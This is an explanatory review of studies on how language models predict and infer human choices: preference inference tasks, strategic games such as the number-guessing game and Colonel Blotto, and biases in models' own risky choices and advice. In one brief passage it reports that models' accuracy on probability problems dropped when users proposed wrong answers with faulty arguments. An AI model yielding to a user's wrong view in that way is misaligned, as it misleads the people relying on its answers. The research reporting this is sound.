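Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they take the study as evidence that people attribute almost perfect rationality to others. In another of Jern and colleagues' experiments, 30 online participants treated a repeated choice as better evidence of a preference than a single one. They evidently allowed for some noise in people's choices, because a perfect maximiser would choose the same way every time and the repetition would add nothing.

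It is also hard to tell from the rankings how much noise people assume in others' choices. Jern and colleagues replaced the logit rule with one in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility, and the correlation for candies fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Yet someone who values X at 6 and A at 2 would choose X 98% of the time under the logit rule and only 75% of the time under the proportional one.

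### The same task for language models

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so they showed each model two choices at a time and asked which one more strongly suggested a preference for X. Each full run covered all 1,081 pairs and ranked the choices by how often the model picked them. They ran most models 43 times for candies and 42 times for shocks, to match the number of students, but ran Claude 3 Opus only five times for each because of the cost. They shuffled the items and options to stop the models from favouring a position or reproducing the published results.

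The table gives the correlation between each model's ranking and the human one.

| Model | Candies, immediate | Candies, reasoned | Shocks, immediate | Shocks, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

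Reasoning helped every model a great deal. Without it, GPT-4o's ranking for candies was closer to the surprise rule (0.77) than to the human ranking, so the model may have treated unusual choices as informative even when they had no bearing on X.

For shocks, GPT-4o's reasoned ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to either rational model's (0.68 and 0.74). Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may use some of the same shortcuts as people. This would fit the evidence that many of the students relied on a single cue, but nobody has checked whether GPT-4o used the same cues.

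Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume rationality both when they predict choices and when they interpret them. The evidence from the inference task is weaker than that from the gambles. A high correlation with the rational models shows that a language model assumes people favour what they like, but not how reliably it assumes they do so, since very different assumptions about noise produce nearly the same ranking. The candy choices also couldn't test for the best-known biases, because every option was certain, leaving no small probabilities to overweight, and no option mixed gains with losses.

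A stricter test would ask a model for both a prediction and an inference about the same situation and check whether they agree. A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would do this by using Bayes' theorem to calculate which inferences the model should draw, given its own predictions.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) shows why good predictions may not be enough to establish theory of mind. GPT-4o predicted whether a character would open a nearby box or cross the room to a basket, and its answers best fitted a model of someone who weighs desires, effort and beliefs. But that model predicts "box" 85% of the time, so the task is fairly easy, and the paper concludes that GPT-4o lacks core features of the ability.

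### Matching expectations while missing behaviour

There is more direct evidence that people overestimate each other's rationality. In four experiments, Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, found that people expect others to be closer to risk neutrality (choosing by expected value) than they really are. This was true both for choices where people avoid risk and for choices where they seek it.

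Participants in Hsee and Weber's *A fundamental prediction error* (1997) made a somewhat different mistake. They predicted that others would be more risk-seeking than themselves, for both gains and losses, even when accurate predictions earned money. Both studies imply that forecasters underestimate others' caution in choices where people avoid risk. The studies disagree about choices where people seek risk, because Faro and Rottenstreich's participants underestimated how much risk others would seek.

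Hsee and Weber propose that the error occurs because forecasters consult their own feelings about a risk but struggle to imagine that a stranger feels as strongly. It disappeared when the other person was vivid to the forecaster rather than abstract. Liu and colleagues' standard prompts about gambles also described an anonymous participant.

If people overestimate human rationality as the models do, they are poor judges of whether a model behaves like a person. Liu and colleagues point out that many studies measure the realism of simulated behaviour by asking people how human it seems. A simulated participant who nearly always takes the better gamble may seem human to these judges because they expect people to do the same. This would explain how language models can be convincing in everyday interactions and still fail to match people's recorded choices.

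The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. Researchers could do so by showing judges two sets of choices between gambles, one from people and one from a model, and asking which is human. If the explanation is right, the judges should often pick the model's. Meanwhile, researchers checking whether simulated participants are accurate should compare their choices with those of real people, and not rely on how lifelike they seem.

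### From candies to real preferences

In the candy task, an observer knew nothing about the items and had no reason to think people generally like one more than another. Outside the laboratory, an observer can guess some preferences before seeing any choices, for example because most people prefer cheap flights to expensive ones.

The rational models also add up the utilities of items as if they were independent. Jern and colleagues give the example of a Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player, which are worth far more together than apart. They also describe a commuter who can drive or take a bus. If the bus company paints half its buses a different colour, the logit rule treats the two colours as separate alternatives to driving and infers a stronger liking for the car, although nothing relevant has changed.

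Real options also differ in many more ways than five candies do. *From Weights to Words* (2026) notes that when options differ along perhaps thousands of dimensions, the observed choices fit too many sets of preferences. An observer then needs good assumptions about which differences people care about. The paper reports that language models learn such assumptions from text and, when asked, can explain a choice reasonably in words.

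A reasonable explanation of a person's choices may still be wrong. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in a suitably rescaled environment, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching alone.

### Learning a traveller's tastes

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn from a series of choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It was then told which flight the user preferred. For each feature, a simulated user had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. The 624 users covered every combination except having no preferences at all. A program that applied Bayes'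 theorem exactly provided the upper limit on performance.

| Who recommended the flight | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama-3-70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Most of the eight models tested barely improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds.

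Here the models failed to combine evidence from several choices, which the candy task never required. They did not fail because they overestimated human rationality, since the simulated users always chose the flight that suited them best and a model that assumed perfect rationality would have been right. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a later article about this research, reports that untrained models tend to fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

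Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. This raised the final accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 37% to 76%. Training on the correct answers instead raised it to only 61%, perhaps because an assistant that is always right gives a model no example of how to act when unsure. The trained models also got better at recommending hotels and online shopping products.

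Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested whether these models had learned more than a pattern of answers. They trained simple statistical tools to read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. The estimates were more accurate in the Gemma model that had imitated the Bayesian program than in the one trained on correct answers. Transferring the first model's estimates into the second made the second model's recommendations more Bayesian, though still less so than the first model's. At least part of the improvement from imitating the Bayesian program therefore came from a belief about the user's preferences that the model could use to make recommendations.

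Qiu and colleagues asked 500 real people to state their preferences and then choose among flights. The trained models and the Bayesian program both did much worse with them than with simulated users, because many people's choices contradicted their stated preferences. The trained models handled these contradictions better than the Bayesian program did. Untrained models did well at first because most people like cheap flights, but they learned nothing more about each person.

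Such a contradiction doesn't show which answer was mistaken. A person may choose carelessly, or may misjudge how much she cares about price until she sees the flights. She may also have preferences that four separate ratings cannot express, such as accepting a stop only if it saves a lot of money.

Some people have no settled preference to discover. *Beyond expert users* (2026) introduces a shopping test in which simulated customers form opinions about a product's features during the conversation. Frontier models often failed to help them form these opinions, even though the customers never changed or forgot an opinion once they had formed it.

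Richer situations were also difficult for reasoning models from 2025. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of characters walking to food trucks or collecting packages on another planet. The models were asked what the characters wanted, what they believed or which ground they found hard to cross. The judgements of OpenAI's o3 had an average correlation of 0.63 with people's. A hybrid system did better, using the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate the scene into a formal description, and a separate program to apply the logit rule and Bayes' theorem to it. Some of o3's errors may have come from misreading the pictures, so its score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.97 for candies.

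### Two kinds of alignment

Developers usually describe alignment as making an AI system act according to human preferences and values. Liu and colleagues argue that this is ambiguous when people behave one way and expect others to behave another way. They propose training separate models to align with human expectations and with human behaviour. A model aligned with behaviour would reproduce the shortcuts people take to save effort, which would make it more useful as a simulated participant, while a model aligned with expectations would avoid them.

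They also suggest how training might produce each kind. Learning from answers that people wrote could bring a model closer to human behaviour, while learning from people's ratings of answers could bring it closer to what the raters expect. This is a hypothesis, and it is somewhat at odds with another of their suggestions, that edited text gives models a false picture of people because editors remove the mistakes. Carefully written example answers would also lack those mistakes.

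The proposal makes sense for a model's own conduct. Qiu and colleagues similarly expect that most assistants should follow sound standards of reasoning instead of copying human errors. But an assistant needs to know about those errors even if it doesn't make them. A financial adviser who never panics still has to foresee which clients will sell when the market falls. Training two separate models would not solve this problem, because the same model would have to reason well and accurately predict how other people reason.

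Bayes' theorem allows for this combination because P(c | u) can describe a biased chooser as easily as a rational one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) note in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time violate the usual assumption of nearly optimal choice, so a system that relies on this assumption can learn distorted preferences.

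Some evidence suggests that training models for human approval can make them less accurate about human behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-training usually made models worse at predicting people's choices in repeated strategic games, but better at predicting them in one-shot games and lotteries.

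## Predicting how people play strategic games

In a game, unlike a gamble, the outcome depends partly on what other players do, so a good player has to predict their choices. Researchers can therefore look for a language model's beliefs about people in the moves it makes. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play a number-guessing game and concluded that models tend to assume more sophisticated opponents than human players do. Their figures support this for some models and settings but not for others, and in two other games models seemed to reason less deeply than people.

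### The number-guessing game and level-k reasoning

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The game is also called the Keynesian beauty contest, after a 1936 passage by the economist John Maynard Keynes that *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) reprints. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize goes to whoever best matches the average preference. To win, a reader has to guess what the other readers will choose, knowing that they are guessing too.

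Level-k reasoning is a way of describing how many steps of this guessing a player goes through. A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two thirds of 50, and a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1. In general:

choice at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 50 | 33 | 22 | 15 | 10 |

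The numbers approach 0, which is the game's Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone if everyone chooses 0. But 0 is usually a bad choice against real people. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students in 1995, they chose 37 on average and none chose 0. The best number was therefore about 24, close to the level 2 choice.

With only two players, the lower number always wins, because two thirds of the average lies below the midpoint between the two choices. Choosing 0 is therefore a weakly dominant strategy: it never does worse than any other number, whatever the opponent chooses, and sometimes does better. Yet in a 2008 experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of audience members at economics and psychology conferences chose 0.

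### Replaying 16 experiments with language models

Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 versions of the game from five earlier studies of human players. They gave each version 50 times to Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The prompt explained the rules and described the opponents, who might be first-year economics students, the audience of a game theory conference, or people who were angry or sad. Some opponents had scored high or low on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone resists an obvious but wrong answer.

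All five models adjusted in the expected direction in each of six comparisons. In games with 18 players, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 21 against first-year students and 15 against game theorists. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17 against people with low reflection scores and almost exactly 0 against people with high ones.

The models also tended to choose lower numbers than people did. The table shows the four 18-player versions with a known human average. The "winning number" is the target fraction multiplied by that average, so it is roughly what a player who predicted people perfectly would have chosen.

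| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
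| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In 18 of these 20 cases, the model's average choice is below people's. But this doesn't show that the models overestimated people, because the winning number is also always below people's average. The models chose less than the winning number in 11 cases and more in nine.

An article on HSE University's website, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, reports that models often play "too smart" and lose. This fairly describes Llama 4 Maverick, whose average choice of 2.8 would make sense only if students averaged about 4. They averaged 37. But it doesn't fit GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which chose numbers above the winning one in three of the four versions, as if they expected people to reason less than people actually did.

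The averages also depend on wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the prompt without changing the rules, GPT-4o mini's average for the second version in the table rose from 22 to 34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 15 to 7. The overall patterns stayed the same, but a gap of a few points between a model and people means little.

A model's size also affects the number it chooses. In the same version of the game, the smaller of Meta's older Llama models, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 43, which was higher than the human average. The larger one, with 405 billion, averaged 18.

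In the two-player games, the models averaged between 19 and 26 against first-year students, even though a player who chooses 0 cannot lose. Llama 4 Maverick chose 0 in most of its games against conference audiences but averaged 19 against students. A player who understood why 0 is dominant would choose it against both. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all the models' explanations from these games, and it found none that gave the argument for dominance. Most people miss this argument too, so the models resembled them in this respect.

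### Prediction or role-play

The prompt told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". So when a model picks a low number against game theorists, it may be predicting that they will pick low numbers, or it may be imitating a game theorist.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Against first-year economics students, GPT-4o averaged 26. If it was playing a typical student, it was slightly too sophisticated, since the students averaged 29. But the winning number was about 20, so if GPT-4o was trying to beat the students, it gave them too little credit. The instruction to be like the opponents supports the first reading, while the rules of the game support the second.

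Some of the models' explanations contain predictions. In one two-player game against first-year students, GPT-4o mini wrote that they might choose around 50, which would make 33 a good answer. It then allowed for others thinking the same way and chose 22. But a written explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its number, and the study did not collect forecasts of the opponents' average to compare with the real one.

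*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models based on behavioural science, avoids this confusion by separating the task of predicting a particular person's behaviour from the task of choosing one's own move. In the second task, models play number-guessing games against the recorded choices of real players. Each model then has a clear goal, and its score depends on what those players chose.

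### The 11–20 money request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern in a simpler game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

Asking for 20 is the obvious choice and counts as level 0. Someone who expects it should ask for 19 and collect 39, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on down. For any request x below 20:

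expected payoff = x + 20 × P(the other player asks for x + 1)

Asking for 17 therefore pays more on average than asking for a safe 20 if the other player has more than a 15% chance of asking for 18. The 108 people in the original experiment typically chose 17, which is level 3.

Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models from early 2024 or before. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, which is about two levels of reasoning below people. GPT-3.5's requests covered every level and varied more than people's.

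A request for 19 or 20 could come from caution instead of shallow reasoning, since 20 is the largest guaranteed payment. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing 19 was loss aversion. That explanation is doubtful because its requests did not change in a version of the game where every number from 11 to 19 carried the same fixed cost. Claude 3 Opus's stated reason for choosing high numbers was fairness to the other player. Both Claude 3 models in the study also sometimes misread the rules as giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more.

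These answers are weak evidence of how the models represent people. The instructions mentioned only "another player", and a model that misinterprets the bonus has no reason to predict the other player's request. The answers do show that the models were poor stand-ins for human participants. Asking the larger models to reason step by step made little difference, and giving models the age, sex, income and other details of real participants did not bring the spread of answers closer to the human one. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the original participants' choices and reasons matched their distribution, and it may have copied them.

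### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared people and models in a game with far more possible moves. In their version of Colonel Blotto, a classic resource-allocation game, two presidential candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the candidate who wins more states wins the match.

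The simplest plan is to send 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. An opponent who foresees this can nearly give up one state and send 12 trips to each of the others, winning at least seven of them. Someone who foresees that can give up two states, and so on. Dagaev and colleagues use the number of states that receive more than 11 trips as a rough measure of a strategy's level. A level-4 strategy has five such states, just enough for a majority.

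The winning strategy in the first tournament, which had only human players, assigned 13, 17, 21, 21 and 13 trips to five states and between three and five to each of the other four. The small allocations matter because they win states that an opponent has abandoned. More steps of reasoning did not bring steady improvement, and only level 4 clearly beat the even split in all three tournaments.

The third tournament included 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 language models. Each strategy played every other one, earning one point for a win and half a point for a draw. People's strategies took all of the top ten places. About 48% of people's strategies had five strong states, compared with 19% of the models'. The published shares imply that more than half of the models' strategies had at most one state with more than 11 trips, so the models probably often divided trips evenly or nearly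 evenly among the states.

The paper's subtitle, *Humans Outperform LLMs in a Colonel Blotto Tournament*, is true on average, but the models differed widely. Judging from the scores, people averaged about 238 points and models about 175, out of a possible 413. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294, well above the human average. Much weaker models, including one with only a billion parameters, pulled the overall model average down. The human players were also unusual, because they had volunteered for a strategy tournament and more than half had a background in mathematics, computing or natural science.

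### What could reconcile the three games

Familiarity with the game is one possible explanation. When Gao and colleagues asked their models to write out the rules of each game, the models got the number-guessing game right 75–100% of the time and the 11–20 game almost never. A model trained on many accounts of the number-guessing game may reproduce the steps clever players take, from 50 to 33 to 22 and eventually to 0, and so give a sophisticated answer without working out what its particular opponents will do. Familiarity would also explain why models used the same chain of reasoning with two players, where a simpler argument is enough.

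The explanation fits Colonel Blotto less well. Economists have written about the game for a century, and the method of counting levels comes from a 2012 experiment. Dagaev and colleagues did not test whether the models knew this work. Knowing it might not have helped much, because a good Blotto strategy depends on many exact numbers that no standard answer supplies.

The order in which models gave their reasoning and their answer may also have mattered. The number-guessing study asked for the reasoning before the number, while the Blotto tournaments asked for the nine numbers before the explanation, so a model that did not reason privately had to choose its numbers first. The four best Blotto models all reason before they answer. But some smaller reasoning models did badly, and step-by-step prompts had little effect on the larger models in the 11–20 game, so order can't be the whole explanation.

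The three games also measure different things. In the number-guessing game, a low number looks sophisticated even when it loses, while in Blotto a strategy scores well only if it suits the opponents it faces. A model can therefore use many steps of reasoning in one game and few in another, and predict people poorly in both. Together, the results are better evidence that models predict human opponents poorly than that they consistently overestimate how strategically people reason.

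A more direct test would ask a model to predict how people will play, then to choose its own move, and compare both answers with human data. All three studies also used one-shot games, and Shapira and colleagues found that post-training affects predictions differently in one-shot and repeated games.

### What people expect of language models

People have the opposite problem when they play against a model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the number-guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

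The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. Barak and Costa-Gomes found this surprising, because cooperating does not increase the total prize.

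Both expectations were wrong. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to play the game, and each chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. It could hurt players in a game where overestimating an opponent leads to a worse move.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the students always played against people first, and practice alone may have lowered their later numbers. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first game of the experiment. Without that session, the difference in averages falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) found a similar effect with a different design. Its participants overestimated AI when they faced people advised by it, and reasoned at higher levels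 as a result.

In the Blotto tournaments, however, people hardly changed their strategies when models joined. They may have had less reason to, because at least half of their opponents were still human. But if people do play differently against AI, a model trained only on games between people will make worse predictions about the people who play against it.

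## Biases in the models' own choices

Many researchers give language models the tests that psychologists give to people, and score the models' answers. These tests measure whether a model's own choices are biased, not whether it predicts that people's choices will be. The models' own choices matter because people ask models for advice and let them make decisions. Recent reasoning models follow expected value more closely than people do when a question states the odds. But models also have biases that people lack or show less strongly, especially in moral advice.

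### Passing the textbook tests

Early language models failed many classic tests of judgement. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve such tasks, ten times each. GPT-4 gave the right answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time, while the smallest Llama 2 model did so less than 3% of the time. Most of the wrong answers differed from those people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error most often, in 22% of its answers, and GPT-4 made it in 4%. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on classic tests.

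A model may pass a famous test only because its training data contained it. Avena and colleagues therefore collected 20 counterintuitive probability problems, rewording the well-known ones, and compared them with 50 standard textbook exercises. They tested eight models, each with and without chain-of-thought. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. The best model on the counterintuitive problems, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, reached 84%. Performance was more than 20% lower on average on disguised versions of famous paradoxes than on the originals.

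One of the disguised problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants the more valuable sheep, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. The host chooses at random among the unchosen doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary one. This is certain to happen if the contestant has picked the valuable sheep, but has only an even chance of happening if she has picked the car, so staying wins two times out of three. Several models still recommended switching, which suggests they were relying on the answer to the original puzzle.

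Wrong hints also misled every model. Accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms when the user proposed a wrong answer, and by 34% when the user supported it with a faulty argument generated by another model. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce this effect.

*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a broader set of tests, from psychology, economics and game theory, and also found that language models, especially large ones, were highly rational overall. But part of the benchmark consists of questionnaires about topics such as self-reflection and the enjoyment of thinking, and a model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it will choose.

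### Gambles with stated odds

Ge and colleagues compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 Americans. They used three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared both as possible gains and as possible losses. Some questions stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. These variations gave 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times.

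The researchers also compared each model with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. Three frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with this chooser. The correlations for four conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5.

The conversational models departed from expected value, but their choices did not closely match people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human choices, at only 0.42, and the reasoning models' correlations were lower still. One reason for the conversational models' poor match is that the order of the options strongly influenced them, while it affected people and reasoning models much less. Favouring whichever option comes first is irrational, but prospect theory doesn't predict it.

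People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's. Ge and colleagues think this is probably because they picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the theory. In choices13k, the correlation for majority choices was 0.48. The maximiser is also a harsh standard for the first pair in the table, where choosing the "wrong" option costs about 1% of the expected payoff. Because the study has only three pairs, it is better evidence of differences between models than of how irrational people are.

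For the gain and loss results, Ge and colleagues call a chooser consistent if the share choosing A among gains equals the share choosing B among losses. The maximiser is consistent because the option with the larger expected gain also has the larger expected loss. But a person who follows prospect theory can be consistent too, by taking the sure 3,500 as a gain and gambling to avoid it as a loss. A chooser with a high score can therefore still have a well-known human bias. This may help explain why people were more consistent than the conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers.

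### Lists of past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version of this, in which the models and human participants read their lists of past payoffs but had not made the earlier choices themselves. They call the resulting difference the description–history gap.

The lists made every frontier model less like the maximiser and more like people. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and dramatic for the conversational ones. Smaller open models also changed a good deal, including most of those built for reasoning. Lists had the opposite effect on people, whose choices followed expected value more closely when they read them.

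A short list of outcomes can misrepresent the odds. A payoff with a 10% chance is missing from about 12% of lists of 20 outcomes, so a reader may never learn that it exists. Many models chose more rationally with 100 outcomes than with 20, and even the longer lists took up only a small part of the text the models could handle at once. In practice, a model advising on investments or suppliers will often have past results but no stated odds, so tests with explicit probabilities may overestimate how rational its advice will be.

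Asking for an explanation also changed the choices. Most models chose more like the maximiser when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but they were often less like it when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for the short one. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed. The instructions asked for the letter of the chosen option "plus" an explanation, so a model that doesn't reason privately may have chosen before explaining anything. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

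### Mathematical training and written reasoning

Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version to find out what separates the two kinds. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices, with separate values for gains and losses of β, the parameter for how decisive the choices are. Choices are almost random when β is 0.01, and the researchers capped it at 1,000.

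| Model | Version | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These figures are for gambles with stated odds. In all three pairs, the reasoning or mathematical version chose more decisively and more like the maximiser, and Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. Olmo's developers also published copies of the model from successive stages of post-training. The later stages had no consistent effect on its choices, so the researchers suspect that the difference arises in the first stage, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

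The Olmo pair also complicates this conclusion. Its developers built the conversational version from a copy of the reasoning version that had already completed that first stage, so some training in reasoning is not enough to make a model choose like the maximiser if later training makes it conversational. The reasoning versions also work through a problem before answering, while the conversational versions usually don't when the instructions ask for a single letter. This written reasoning could directly cause the maximiser-like choices, and training could teach a model to use it well.

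In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that written reasoning matters. They tested whether models' preferences met the conditions of expected utility theory, such as ranking options consistently. Models with reasoning enabled met them more often, across model families and sizes. They then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. In choices between a sure gain and a gamble, it switched sharply from one to the other where their expected values were equal. It showed almost no distortion of probabilities and little sign of loss aversion.

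The model still behaved oddly in some ways. When two bets had the same expected value, it strongly preferred the one with known odds, a preference people share and psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues also found a reversed endowment effect. People usually value an object more once they own it, but the model valued it less.

### Induced fear and anger

Studies of people generally find that fear makes them more cautious and anger makes them more willing to take risks. Tak and colleagues tested whether emotion had similar effects on Qwen3-4B. They induced each emotion either by describing it in the prompt and asking the model to simulate it, or by adding a pattern associated with it directly to the model's internal activity.

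Prompting shifted the model's choices in the same direction as people's, but much too far. With even mild fear in the prompt, the model never gambled, however good the odds. With anger, it gambled more often even when the gamble was worth less than the sure gain. The internal method had smaller and less reliable effects, but the model's choices still depended on what the gamble was worth. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. The internal method reproduced this effect, while prompting made the model slightly more averse.

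When a prompt tells a model to act afraid, the model's answers partly reflect how it predicts a frightened person would behave, and not just its own choices. In one of Tak and colleagues' illustrations, the model calculates that a gamble has the higher expected value, then refuses it because the user wants it to show fear. If the model is predicting how people behave, it greatly overestimates the effect of mild fear. A researcher who used such prompts to simulate anxious investors would find that the simulated investors always refused to invest.

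### The same odds in different words

A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a change in choice caused by changing only how the options are described. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives a medical example in which most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are identical. Ge and colleagues turned real gains into real losses, so they did not test for this effect.

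In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' advice about health, money, careers and legal disputes changes with how a probability is described. They wrote 240 scenarios, set the probability of a good outcome at four levels from 20% to 80%, and described it either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of not succeeding. Seven models advised "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The advice differed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

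The advice reversed completely, from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes", in only 42 of 6,644 comparisons. The most common change was that a model was uncertain when it read about success but advised against the action when it read about failure. In a smaller test with three models, answers differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeats of the same one, so random variation cannot explain the effect. Converting the probabilities to one standard form before the model answered cut the rate of changes in that test from 34% to 7%.

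Ge and colleagues found that gain and loss framing had almost no effect on the choices of some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the same model's advice changed in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The difference makes sense if models resist framing only when they can calculate an answer. In the three pairs of gambles, a model can choose by multiplying payoffs by probabilities. No similar calculation can determine whether a patient should accept a treatment with a 40% chance of success, so in a borderline case a slight change in emphasis can lead the model to advise refusal.

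The models' choices also depend on the subject and language of the scenario. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave models geopolitical scenarios described in terms of either gains or losses. In a trade dispute, the models chose to negotiate 82% of the time under the gain description and 88% under the loss description. In a border conflict described in French, they chose to escalate 3.3% of the time under the gain description and 6.4% under the loss description. Both rates were well above those for the English scenarios.

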